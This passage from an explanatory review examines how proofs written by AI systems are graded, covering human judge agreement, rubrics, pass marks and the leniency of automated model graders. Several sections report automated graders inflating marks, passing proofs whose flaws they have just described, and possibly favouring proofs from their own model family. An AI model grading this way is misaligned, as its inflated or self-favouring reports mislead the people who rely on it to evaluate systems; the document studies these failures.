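This gives a p of about 5%. The true rate could be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. If two judges miss the same flaw, the formula counts their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that judges are as likely to pass an incorrect proof as to fail a correct one. But when the coordinator reviewed the disagreements, most arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. If all of them arose this way, the 90.4% agreement, with 43% of the proofs marked correct, would mean that each judge passed about 8% of incorrect proofs and that only about 38% of the proofs were correct. In this extreme case, the oversights would inflate the reported score by about five points.

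After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges a summary that the model o4-mini wrote of each proof, with a list of up to four possible problems. They told the model not to give a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the team compared how often human verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

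This is some evidence that the judges did not start copying the model, but it is a weak test of whether the summaries changed their marks, because the team did not assign summaries at random and added harder problems during the project. Judges could also have become harsher without agreeing with o4-mini any less often, if they failed more of the proofs it failed as well as more of those it passed. This is plausible because the team told the model to list every possible problem and warned it that if it found none, it probably hadn't looked closely enough. Giving summaries to a random half of the judges would have been more informative. The team did leave summaries out of its experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, since the model's opinion could otherwise have influenced both the choice and the grade.

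Dekoninck and colleagues also compared human and automated graders on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time in one attempt, and 90.8% when they took the majority of five attempts. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 85.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 61.4%. They called the best models human-level judges because two human graders agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. That figure comes from a different set of proofs, although both sets are mostly from the same kinds of contest. On 560 undergraduate solutions, agreement with the human verdict fell to 83.6% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini.

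These results come from 2025 models. The best model in the corpus solved 35% of the problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, whereas GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 contest. In newer comparisons, automated and human graders still disagreed on 14.1% of 600 proofs in university subjects (*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, 2026) and 12.1% of 1,000 proofs (*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, 2026).

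The human verdict is not always better in such cases. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the disputed proofs without knowing who had given which verdict. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the automated graders on 18. Some disputes were about whether an olympiad proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, similar to the dispute over the five-line proof in Weber's interviews.

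### Does more expertise mean lower scores?

The Open Proof Corpus indirectly supports the idea that the mark depends on the grader's expertise. Overlooked errors caused most of the grading disagreements. If experts overlook fewer errors, they should pass fewer incorrect proofs and give lower scores to a system that makes many subtle mistakes. But the corpus has no comparison between more and less expert judges, so it can't show that experts overlook fewer errors.

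In the calculus experiment, pure mathematicians were much stricter than applied ones. Both groups were active researchers, so this is not better evidence about the effect of expertise. The groups differed in field, and perhaps in how often they swap limits and integrals without comment in their own work.

Graders can be stricter or more lenient outside their own field. An analyst whom Weber interviewed could judge a proof in analysis partly by the flow of the argument, but checked every step in number theory because intuition was less reliable there. A specialist in algebraic combinatorics reported reading more carefully within that speciality. In an unfamiliar field, the specialist said, "my inclination would probably be just to believe it", at least if the proof was in print. An AI proof lacks the endorsement of publication, so this mathematician might trust it less.

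Greater expertise can also raise a score. One of the number theory proofs Weber used was a valid one from the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Four of the eight mathematicians could not confirm one of its steps. Three gave no verdict and the fourth called the proof "probably valid". A number theorist would probably have passed it. If an evaluation counts only confirmed proofs as correct, doubts like these lower the system's score for sound proofs. However, the interviews allowed at most 20 minutes per proof, and some of the four might have settled the question with more time.

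Highly qualified graders sometimes disagree too. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on graph theory, two human experts assessed answers to graduate-level problems. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57 for one set of answers and 0.52 for another, which is only moderate agreement. The olympiad judges' kappa in the Open Proof Corpus was about 0.80, assuming the double-marked proofs had the same share of correct proofs as the rest. The higher figure doesn't show that former contestants are better graders, because graduate-level proofs are harder to check and the two projects gave different instructions. Experts also split over the solution that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, gave to Problem 8 in First Proof's first round.

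No published study appears to have tested the effect of expertise directly, by giving the same AI proofs to graders of different levels. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) comes close, comparing grading by graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants, but it concerns coursework. It also notes that earlier research rarely took graders' expertise into account.

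Such a test should include both correct proofs and proofs with known errors. If specialists gave a lower average mark than former contestants, the average alone would not show whether the specialists had caught more errors or rejected more correct proofs.

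## How much does the score depend on the rubric and the pass mark?

Two equally expert graders can find the same faults in a proof and still give it different marks because they follow different rules. Those rules are the rubric and, when an evaluator reports how many problems a system solved, the pass mark. Evaluators often have to write the rubric themselves because competitions typically don't publish their marking schemes. The expert graders for *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests AI systems on recent contests, write their own schemes and try to keep them close to the official ones.

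### What a rubric decides

Most olympiad rubrics give some credit for an unfinished proof, but they differ on what counts as progress. Ma and colleagues had AI models draft rubrics from official solutions, and their expert reviewers complained that the drafts usually gave points for steps along the official route. For one problem from the USEMO, an American contest, the official scheme instead gave points according to how strong a bound a contestant justified. A contestant who proved a weaker bound by an original route could earn points under the official scheme but none under the draft. The reviewers' most serious complaint was that many drafts gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula.

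A rubric also determines how many points a proof loses for a gap that the writer could easily fix. It may take off a point, cap the total, or withhold the points for the step that contains the gap. Combining these penalties can deduct points twice for one fault. Ma and colleagues found their automated grader doing this to a solution to a problem from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The solution handled several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression. Deducting twice can reduce a partly correct solution like this one to zero.

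Sometimes a proof uses a method that the rubric's author did not foresee, and a grader who insists on the listed steps will mark it down even if it is complete. Ma and colleagues told their human graders to treat the rubric as a guide rather than a checklist. They told their automated grader to match each step of such a proof to the rubric item that serves the same purpose.

Rubrics also differ on what a proof may cite. Ma and colleagues told the systems writing the proofs that they could use a theorem famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, but that citing an advanced result from a research paper would get a zero. That rule is reasonable for an olympiad but would not work in research mathematics, where proofs routinely depend on recent papers.

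### One proof under three rubrics

Suppose an AI system has to prove that if three positive numbers a, b and c multiply to 1, their sum is at least 3. It answers as follows.

Take the three numbers whose sum is as small as possible. If two of them differ, say a and b, replace each with √(ab). The product is still 1, but the sum is smaller, because a + b > 2√(ab). This contradicts the choice of the numbers, so all three must be equal. Each is therefore 1, and the smallest possible sum is 3.

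The replacement step is correct, but the proof assumes that a smallest sum exists. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that no unequal triple gives the smallest sum. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, because any whole number n above 1 is smaller than n² and so cannot be the largest.

The gap is easy to repair here. If the sum is at most 3, each number is at most 3. Each is also at least 1/9, because the other two multiply to at most 9. By a standard theorem, a continuous function has a minimum on a closed and bounded region like this one.

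Three graders write the same comment on the proof. They say that the idea is right and that the proof doesn't show a minimum exists, but that this gap is easy to fix. Each grader then applies a different rubric.

| Rubric | Rules | Mark out of 7 | Passes at 6? | Passes at 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4 points for the replacement step, 2 for deducing that the numbers are all 1, 1 for showing that a minimum exists | 6 | Yes | Yes |
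| Capped | At most 4 points for a proof that assumes a minimum exists | 4 | No | Yes |
| Nearly all or nothing | 7 points for a complete proof, 6 if it has only slips, 1 for useful progress | 1 | No | No |

The graders agree about the mathematics, and none of them is lenient or harsh. The mark the proof deserves depends on the rubric, so all three marks can be free of grading bias. The reported score can still mislead many readers, who will take "solved" to mean that the proof was complete. Suppose a system writes 100 proofs, of which 30 are complete, 20 have a gap like this one and 50 are worthless. With a pass mark of 6, the system solves 50% of the problems under the step-by-step rubric and 30% under either of the others.

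Each rubric is defensible. The proof contains the main idea, and First Proof's referees would probably have asked only for minor revisions, since a specialist could make the repair unsupervised. But a stricter grader could argue that the missing check is the only difference between this proof and the nonsense about the number 1.

Another system might answer in one line by citing the theorem that the average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean. This answer is correct and complete, and it gets 7 under a rubric that allows famous theorems, but it could get 0 under one that treats the problem as a special case of the theorem and requires contestants to prove it from scratch.

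### Points and solved problems

IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems built by Luong and colleagues, has a grading guideline that is close to all or nothing. A correct solution gets 7 points, an almost correct one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1, and a worthless one gets 0. The human experts can depart from the guideline and give any whole number from 0 to 7, but it doesn't describe a 2, 3, 4 or 5. A grader who followed the guideline would have to give the proof above either a 6 or a 1, so a single judgement about the gap would change the score by five points.

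Luong and colleagues report each system's score as a share of the available points. GPT-5 scored 20.0% on the advanced problems, or 42 points out of 210. Six perfect solutions and 24 that earned nothing would give that total, and so would two perfect solutions and 28 that earned one point each. With a pass mark of 6 points, the first set of results would count as 20% of problems solved and the second as 7%. Both ways of reporting are valid, but a reader who mistakes a share of points for a share of problems solved could be off by a factor of three.

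The automated grader for IMO-ProofBench runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and problem-specific grading guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated closely with the experts' (0.96 and 0.93, as mentioned earlier). But an average over 30 problems can hide large errors on single proofs, and Luong and colleagues used human marks for all their main results.

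They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-marked solutions to the advanced problems, which tests graders one proof at a time. The marks are converted into the guideline's four categories. These are about equally common, so a grader can't do well by calling everything incorrect. But this also makes almost correct solutions, whose marks depend most on the rubric, far more common in the test than they would be in most systems' output.

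### Grading with and without a rubric

Ma and colleagues measured how much a rubric changes an automated grader's marks. Their collection, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that three AI models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and experts used it to mark the proofs. Experts judged about 85% of the rubrics reasonable and of high quality. Six models then marked the proofs in four conditions: with a reference solution and the rubric, with only the solution, with only the rubric, and with neither. The table shows each grader's mean signed error in points.

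| Grader | Both | Rubric only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.01 | −0.38 | +0.48 | +0.92 |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | −0.18 | +0.80 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.63 | +0.15 | +1.29 | +1.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.73 | +0.42 | +2.45 | +2.58 |
| o4-mini | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.95 | +1.57 |
| GPT-4o | +1.82 | +1.00 | +1.89 | +2.61 |

All six graders were most generous when they had neither a reference solution nor a rubric. The reference solution alone helped a little, and the rubric alone helped much more. For o3, the average size of an error was 1.68 points with neither, 1.33 with the reference solution alone, 1.07 with the rubric alone and 0.96 with both.

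Adding a reference solution to the rubric raised every grader's marks, probably mostly because the instructions were worded differently. Graders with only the rubric were told to follow it exactly, whereas graders with both could give credit for valid alternatives. When Ma and colleagues gave three of the graders both aids with strict instructions, the marks were close to the rubric-only ones, at −0.30 for o3, +0.32 for Gemini and +0.40 for o4-mini.

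Without the aids, o3 was poor at judging how much progress a proof had made. It overscored proofs that the experts had marked 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points, and it gave proofs that they had marked 5 to 7 0.8 points less than with both aids. It also overscored proofs by 1.4 points on problems that it could not solve itself.

On one Putnam problem, o3 with both aids found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Without the aids, it gave the same proof 7 points and called it essentially correct. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two conditions disagreed most and found that 80% had sophisticated presentation but a fundamental error. A rubric may therefore also reduce the influence of style, because it specifies which claims to check.

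Marks can change when a rubric is rewritten, even if the same model writes both versions from the same official solutions. Ma and colleagues had Gemini write a second set of rubrics with the same prompt. When o3 graded with the second set instead of the first, its mean signed error moved from −0.01 to +0.22 points, a shift of about a fifth of a point in the average mark. The average size of its errors rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and it was 1.20 with rubrics that o3 had written itself.

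The second set of rubrics was not necessarily worse. The experts had marked with the original rubrics, so a grader using the originals had an advantage in matching their marks. The accuracy measured in these experiments therefore partly reflects whether the grader and the experts followed the same rules.

### Partial credit

A rubric matters most for proofs in the middle of the scale. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark two sets of proofs using a general description of the 0–7 scale but no reference solution or rubric. The first set was 90 solutions that Gemini had written to problems shortlisted for the IMO. The second came from MathArena, and they removed most of its zero-scoring solutions to balance the marks.

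On the MathArena solutions, Gemini's marks were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 if every solution had been given the average mark. Gemini still separated good solutions from bad ones well. It typically overmarked solutions that deserved 0 to 4 by a few points, but was much more accurate on those that deserved 5 or more.

How much the inflated marks distort the result therefore depends on how the evaluator reports it. Averaging these marks would make a system with many half-finished proofs look much better than it was. Reporting the share of proofs above a pass mark of 5 would be far more accurate, because a proof that deserves 1 and gets 3 fails either way. In the hundred-proof example earlier, however, the pass mark exaggerated a difference between rubrics.

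*RefGrader* then describes a way to derive a rubric from human solutions posted on an online forum:

1. The model sorts the solutions to a problem into groups that use similar methods.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof under review.
3. It breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. It distributes seven points among the main ideas and writes rules for the smaller steps.
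5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the human solution, and marks what is left against the rubric.

In one variant, the model rates how hard each main idea is to think of and gives more points to the harder ones. In another, it gives points for reaching the same intermediate results as the human solution. The derived rubrics brought Gemini's marks closer to the human marks on every measure in both sets and made its partial credit more reliable.

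Choosing the closest group makes the rubric fairer to an unusual method, as long as someone has already posted a solution that uses it. A proof that uses a new method still gets the rubric for the known method it most resembles.

The same label can also stand for different scores in different evaluations. The study's human graders, who marked the 90 solutions, called a proof "almost correct" if it left out one non-trivial part, and counted this as 4 or 5 points out of 7. On IMO-ProofBench, "almost correct" is worth 6. With a pass mark of 6, a proof with that label would fail in the study and pass on IMO-ProofBench.

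### When a rubric makes graders more generous

In ProofBench, graders became more generous without a rubric. Ospanov and colleagues found the opposite with Trojan-Bench, the test set whose 48 error-filled solutions supplied several figures earlier. It has two versions:

- **Human version.** People planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, aiming for a particular mark under MathArena's rubric. The reference is the mark that two experts agreed on for each proof.
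- **Synthetic version.** Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors in solutions to problems from four contests. It criticised and revised each proof until it judged that the errors matched the intended mark. The reference for these 200 proofs is the intended mark, not a human one.

Automated graders marked the proofs with either both a rubric and a reference solution or neither, so the results can't separate the rubric's effect from the reference solution's. Fourteen graders marked the human version and eight marked the synthetic one. The table shows the mean signed errors of the seven that marked both versions, using the mark each grader gave most often in 16 attempts.

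| Grader | Human version, with rubric | Human version, without | Synthetic version, with rubric | Synthetic version, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.79 | +3.38 | +3.01 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.15 | −1.00 | +2.25 | +0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.81 | −0.31 | +2.07 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +1.35 | −0.25 | +1.67 | +0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.23 | −0.13 | +0.74 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5 | +0.98 | −0.56 | +0.79 | +0.57 |
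| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.54 | −1.35 | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| Average | +1.43 | −0.40 | +1.49 | +0.70 |

Elsewhere, the same paper gives the −0.54 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash as −0.62, the figure quoted earlier. Across all fourteen graders of the human version, the mean error went from +1.48 with the rubric to −0.51 without it, and ten graders went from generous to harsh. One appendix reverses these directions, but the paper's definition of bias, results tables and worked examples all show that graders gave marks that were too high when they had the rubric.

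The bias was smaller without the rubric because the errors cancelled each other more, not because the grading was better. The average size of an error stayed at 2.0 points, and the average correlation with the human marks fell from 0.50 to 0.39.

Many rubrics list the parts of a correct proof, and the worked examples suggest that this can raise marks because a weak grader may look for each part without checking whether the parts fit together. GPT-5 Mini marked a proof that set up the wrong graph and then applied Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, to it. It gave no points for the graph but partial credit for Hall's theorem, even though it noted that this step relied on the faulty graph. The human mark was 0. Kimi-K2.5 gave another worthless proof of the same problem 7 points in all 16 attempts with the rubric, and an average of 0.69 without it. Ospanov and colleagues chose these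 examples because the gaps were so large, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but not the usual size of the effect.

### Why the sign changed in one version and not the other

On the human version, five of the seven graders in the table were generous with the rubric and harsh without it. On the synthetic version, only Qwen3.5-27B made that switch. The synthetic version has an eighth grader, Qwen3.5-9B, which stayed generous. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the contrast between the versions to the reference marks. They think the switch reflects a real difference between marking by a rubric and marking as people do, and that it mostly disappears when the reference marks come from a model that followed a rubric.

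This can't be the main explanation. The reference marks for a set of proofs are the same whether or not the grader sees a rubric, so they cancel in the difference between its two mean signed errors:

**change in mean error = average mark without the rubric − average mark with it**

Without the rubric, the seven graders lowered their marks by an average of 1.8 points on the human version but only 0.8 on the synthetic version. Their mean errors with the rubric were almost the same, at +1.43 and +1.49 respectively, so only the larger drop took most graders' errors below zero.

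The source of the reference marks could affect only the starting point, and apparently had little effect even on that. When experts marked a sample of 50 synthetic proofs, their marks typically differed from the intended ones by 0.77 points. The differences went both ways, so the mean signed difference was only 0.11 points. Human reference marks would therefore probably have produced about the same pattern of signs.

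The proofs are the more likely explanation. The people who planted errors by hand penalised faults in fundamental steps more heavily, and these faults often lost points on several rubric items at once. Claude could closely paraphrase the reference solution wherever a proof was meant to earn full marks, and it put errors only where the proof was meant to lose points. A synthetic proof may therefore have more passages that a grader can recognise as sound without a rubric. Ospanov and colleagues did not test this, and the synthetic version also covers three more contests, which could explain some of the difference.

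Differences between the proofs may also explain why GPT-5, with neither aid, gave 1.03 points too much on ProofBench but 0.56 too little on the human version of Trojan-Bench. ProofBench consists of AI systems' attempts, which averaged only about 2.4 points, and o3 without a rubric overrated weak proofs there and underrated strong ones. The proofs in Trojan-Bench are damaged copies of correct solutions. Many still contain work that earns points under the rubric, but a grader without the rubric may give little credit for it after finding a serious error. So an evaluator can't measure a grader's bias on one collection of proofs and subtract it from the scores on another.

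### Loose and tight rubrics

Graders overlook gaps in a proof when the rubric is loose, but a strict rubric can lead them to fail a valid proof that takes an unexpected route. When Ma and colleagues told three graders to follow the rubric literally and penalise departures from it, each grader's average mark fell by 0.30 to 0.37 points. This brought Gemini and o4-mini closer to the experts' marks, because both had been too generous, but it made o3 too harsh.

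Strict instructions also made all three graders agree less with the experts about which proofs of a problem were better. If strictness had removed only undeserved points, agreement should have improved. The graders probably removed some deserved points too, perhaps because the proofs used methods that were not in the rubric.

Ospanov and colleagues tried to make graders stricter without changing the rubric. In their method, a model writes the best defence it can of each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then judges these defences, checking those for the most promising marks more often. On the human version of Trojan-Bench, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's mean error from +1.38 to +0.34 and raised its weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63. Grading each proof 16 times in the ordinary way and taking the most common mark did not help, because Gemini usually gave the same mark every time.

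Some of the improvement comes from a rule that settles ties in favour of the lower mark. In one example, the model rated the cases for 5 and 7 equally, so the rule gave 5, which matched the human mark. The same method changed Qwen3.5-27B's bias from +1.81 to −0.98, so it can also make a generous grader harsh.

For olympiad problems, the measured harm from loose grading is larger than from strict grading. Graders without a rubric gave weak proofs one or two points too many on average, and some gave full marks to proofs that deserved none. Harm from strict grading is harder to measure because few proofs in these collections use a new method, so low marks for them barely change an average over hundreds of proofs. Several people have usually solved an olympiad problem already, and a rubric can list their methods. A research problem may have one known solution or none, and a system that finds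 a new one may have produced the most valuable proof in the test. That proof is also the one that a rubric based on the known solution is most likely to mark too low.

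## Do automated graders mark proofs more generously than people do?

Most automated graders tested so far have given proofs higher marks than human experts did, although a few are harsher and the size of the gap depends on the proofs. Evaluators use them anyway because expert marking is slow. Gonzalez and colleagues needed more than 1,000 hours of expert marking for about 1,360 proofs, roughly 45 minutes each. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* gives prices from May 2026, when marking one olympiad proof cost about 16 cents with Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a fifth of a cent with GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download.

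Training needs even more marks than testing. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model to write olympiad proofs. The model attempted 64 problems at a time, 16 times each, so every batch needed 1,024 marks. At 45 minutes per proof, experts would need more than 750 hours to mark one batch. The researchers chose GPT-OSS-20B as the grader because it was fast and, in preliminary tests, marked nearly as well as the 120B version.

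### From prompt to score

An automated grader is often a general-purpose model with a long prompt. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) includes one such prompt in full. The prompt describes the model as an expert mathematician, then gives it the problem, a marking scheme, and a correct solution with the points it earned and the reason for each. It then instructs the model to check that every step is present and rigorous, and ends with the proof to be graded. The model replies with points and a reason for each item in the scheme, in a fixed, machine-readable format.

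Small choices in this procedure can affect the mark. Gonzalez and colleagues told their graders to reply with only a number and asked for an explanation afterwards, so writing the explanation could not improve the mark. Their prompt had places for the rubric and the proof, but not for the problem.

Some apparent leniency is also due to rounding, because graders can't always give the mark a proof deserves. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* let its automated graders give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 as the pass mark, so a proof that deserved a 4 had to either fail badly or pass. When a proof needed a pass from each of three graders, they wrongly passed 45 of 1,000 proofs. Human graders had given 32 of those 45 a mark of 4 or 5.

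### An early warning

In 2025, Petrov and colleagues used their prompt to have three models mark proofs from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs came from 11 models that had each attempted the six problems four times, and two experts had already marked each proof. The table shows the experts' average total out of 42 and how many points higher or lower each grading model's total was.

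| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' total | o4-mini | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | −0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | +3.5 | +9.3 | +9.0 |
| o3 | 9.1 | +4.1 | +11.3 | +12.7 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | +7.9 | +13.3 | +15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | +4.4 | +17.3 | +12.9 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | +3.1 | +13.1 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | +2.6 | +8.7 | +12.3 |
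| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +17.5 | +16.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | +5.9 | +22.6 | +17.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | +11.6 | +18.1 | +19.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | +10.2 | +18.6 | +16.2 |
| Average | 4.6 | +4.8 | +14.1 | +12.9 |

Petrov and colleagues reported that automated graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. That figure comes from o3-mini's grading of its own proofs, to which it gave a total of 19.5 and the experts gave 0.9. The factor is so large partly because the experts' score was close to zero. The errors in the ranking were arguably worse, since o3-mini gave its highest total, 23.8, to QwQ, which the experts had placed near the bottom, and ranked the experts' top model ninth.

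The researchers suggest that QwQ did well because it often writes simple solutions that a grader can easily interpret. But elsewhere they describe its solutions as frequently chaotic and barely interpretable, so this explanation is doubtful.

All three graders inflated marks even though they had a marking scheme and a correct solution. They were also weak at the problems they were marking, since none scored more than 8 out of 42 as a contestant. Later models are much better at mathematics, and *QEDBENCH* tested whether they are also stricter graders.

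### University-level proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues collected 272 problems in ten subjects from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams, and reworded them so that models would be less likely to recall a published solution. Five models wrote proofs: GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The 48 experts marked proofs in the areas in which they publish. Where possible, two marked each problem and a third settled disagreements. Their scale had six levels:

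- **1:** a complete and rigorous proof.
- **0.9:** sound logic with a small oversight, such as an edge case left out.
- **0.75:** one small error that doesn't affect the rest.
- **0.5:** several small errors, or one that affects later steps.
- **0.25:** a serious error that invalidates most of the proof.
- **0:** a worthless proof, or a proof of something else.

Seven models then marked the same proofs. The experts' average mark was 0.795. Among the models, GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.830, Gemini 3 Pro 0.855, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.878 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.901.

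The differences are larger with a pass mark of 0.9. The next table compares three graders with the experts, who passed 67.7% of the proofs. The two approximate figures are calculated from the others using the formula for reported scores given earlier.

| Grader | Share passed | False pass rate | Correct proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
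| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best grader overall, yet it passed more than a third of the proofs that the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 had a pass rate closer to the experts' only because it failed more good proofs, which offset more of its false passes. Some of these errors are near misses, because a proof that an expert marked 0.75 and a grader marked 0.9 counts as a false pass. Near misses are less likely to explain the errors of Llama, which passed three quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed.

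The study's best-known figures are +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen and +0.36 for Llama. These are larger than the averages above because each is the grader's average inflation in its most inflated subject. Llama's inflation over all subjects was 0.106. Some graders were harsher than the experts in other subjects. Besides the low marks from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 in complex analysis, Grok 4 marked proofs about algorithms 0.07 lower than the experts did, and Gemini 3 Pro marked them 0.05 lower.

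Llama and Qwen were most generous in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues think that graders tend to reward arguments about discrete structures that only look rigorous. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that a grader with fixed error rates can inflate low scores and deflate high ones, as explained earlier. The models solved some subjects much better than others, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 passing 100% of its differential equations problems but only 27.3% in combinatorics.

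At the error rates in the table, DeepSeek-V3 would mark about 83% of proofs as correct in a subject where 90% were correct, and about 64% in a subject where half were. Its real error rates probably also vary between subjects, as the dispute over unstated steps in complex analysis suggests.

Graders sometimes find a flaw and still mark the proof too generously. One problem asked for a function g for which |g|^p has a finite integral but |g|^q does not for any other exponent q. The proposed function failed for every q below p. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed this out but still gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of the claim. It had to give the mark before the explanation, so it may have found the flaw only after marking. But Gonzalez and colleagues also examined runs in which graders could write an analysis before the mark, and found that graders often described a substantial flaw and then passed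 the proof or marked it too generously. Getting better at finding errors would not necessarily make a grader stricter on such proofs.

### What the two rubrics changed

Each QEDBENCH problem had two rubrics. The expert rubric allowed standard graduate-level theorems, while the course rubric penalised proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted both, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts then revised them repeatedly to match their own standards. GPT-5.2 Pro's good result may be partly due to the rubrics still containing some of its own wording, which could have made them easier for it to apply.

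Switching to the course rubric changed little. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Llama's false pass rate fell only from 74.8% to 72.1%. Graders were still lenient when asked for a plain pass or fail instead of a mark. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a grader's own standard for a good proof largely overrides the instructions.

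The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the experts marked only with the expert rubric. A grader that followed the course rubric perfectly should therefore agree with them less. DeepSeek-V3 did become stricter, failing 16.1% of the proofs that the experts had passed, up from 12.3%, while its false pass rate fell to 35.1%. Because both rubrics were detailed, the result also doesn't contradict the finding by Ma and colleagues that having a rubric at all makes a large difference.

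### Do models favour their own family?

Self-preference is an automated grader's tendency to favour text from its own model family. It is hard to separate from ordinary leniency, because a grader may give its own family high marks while giving everyone else high marks too. The family may also have written better proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues used a regression to allow for both:

**grader's mark = constant + b × expert mark + grader's leniency + s × same family + effect of the proof + noise**

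"Same family" is 1 if the grader and the writer are from the same family and 0 otherwise, so s is how much the family connection adds to the mark. The effect of the proof covers anything about the proof that raises or lowers all the graders' marks together. On the scale from 0 to 1, the estimates of s were −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT, −0.014 for DeepSeek and +0.033 for Gemini.

Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible. They are small compared with Llama's inflation, but Gemini's is statistically significant and about as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's average inflation of 0.035. It could matter in a close comparison between Gemini and another model. The regression also can't estimate the effect for Llama, Qwen or Grok, because none of those families wrote proofs for the test.

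Petrov and colleagues reached a different conclusion about o4-mini, finding it clearly biased towards OpenAI's models. Based on their table, o4-mini overmarked the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points out of 42 and the other seven by 2.8. The paper puts the bias at 41.3%, but its appendix defines that figure as a threshold for differences that could arise by chance, so the marks are easier to interpret.

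These results don't clearly show that graders favor proofs from their own company's models. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, overmarked OpenAI's proofs by 16.0 points and the others by 11.2, a gap of 4.8 points that is almost as large as o4-mini's. The gap for o3-mini, an OpenAI model, was only about two points. The human judges found OpenAI's proofs noticeably clearer than most, and that clarity may have led graders from any company to mark them more generously. The restyling experiment found that style had little effect on the grading of short exercises, but that result may not carry over to these full olympiad proofs, most of which were wrong.

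Other evidence on proofs is mixed. The o3 grader that Ma and colleagues tested undermarked its own proofs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed fewer proofs than the experts did from each of the three models whose work it marked. The shortfall was 2.8 percentage points for the related model DeepSeek-R1, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. Self-preference would produce this order, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

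Earlier work outside proof grading has reported that models strongly tend to approve their own output. Ospanov and colleagues cite this as the reason they did not test Claude Opus 4.6, which had written their synthetic proofs, as a grader. The tendency may be weaker when the grader has a detailed rubric, as the QEDBENCH graders did, but nobody appears to have tested this by removing the rubric.

### Newer graders

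Some models from the first half of 2026 still mark proofs more generously than people do, though others do not. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compares the marks of three inexpensive automated graders with human marks on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. The automated graders saw a reference solution and a general rubric. People passed 34.1% of the solutions. The figures below are calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

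| Grader | Share passed | False pass rate | Correct solutions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 10% | 19% |

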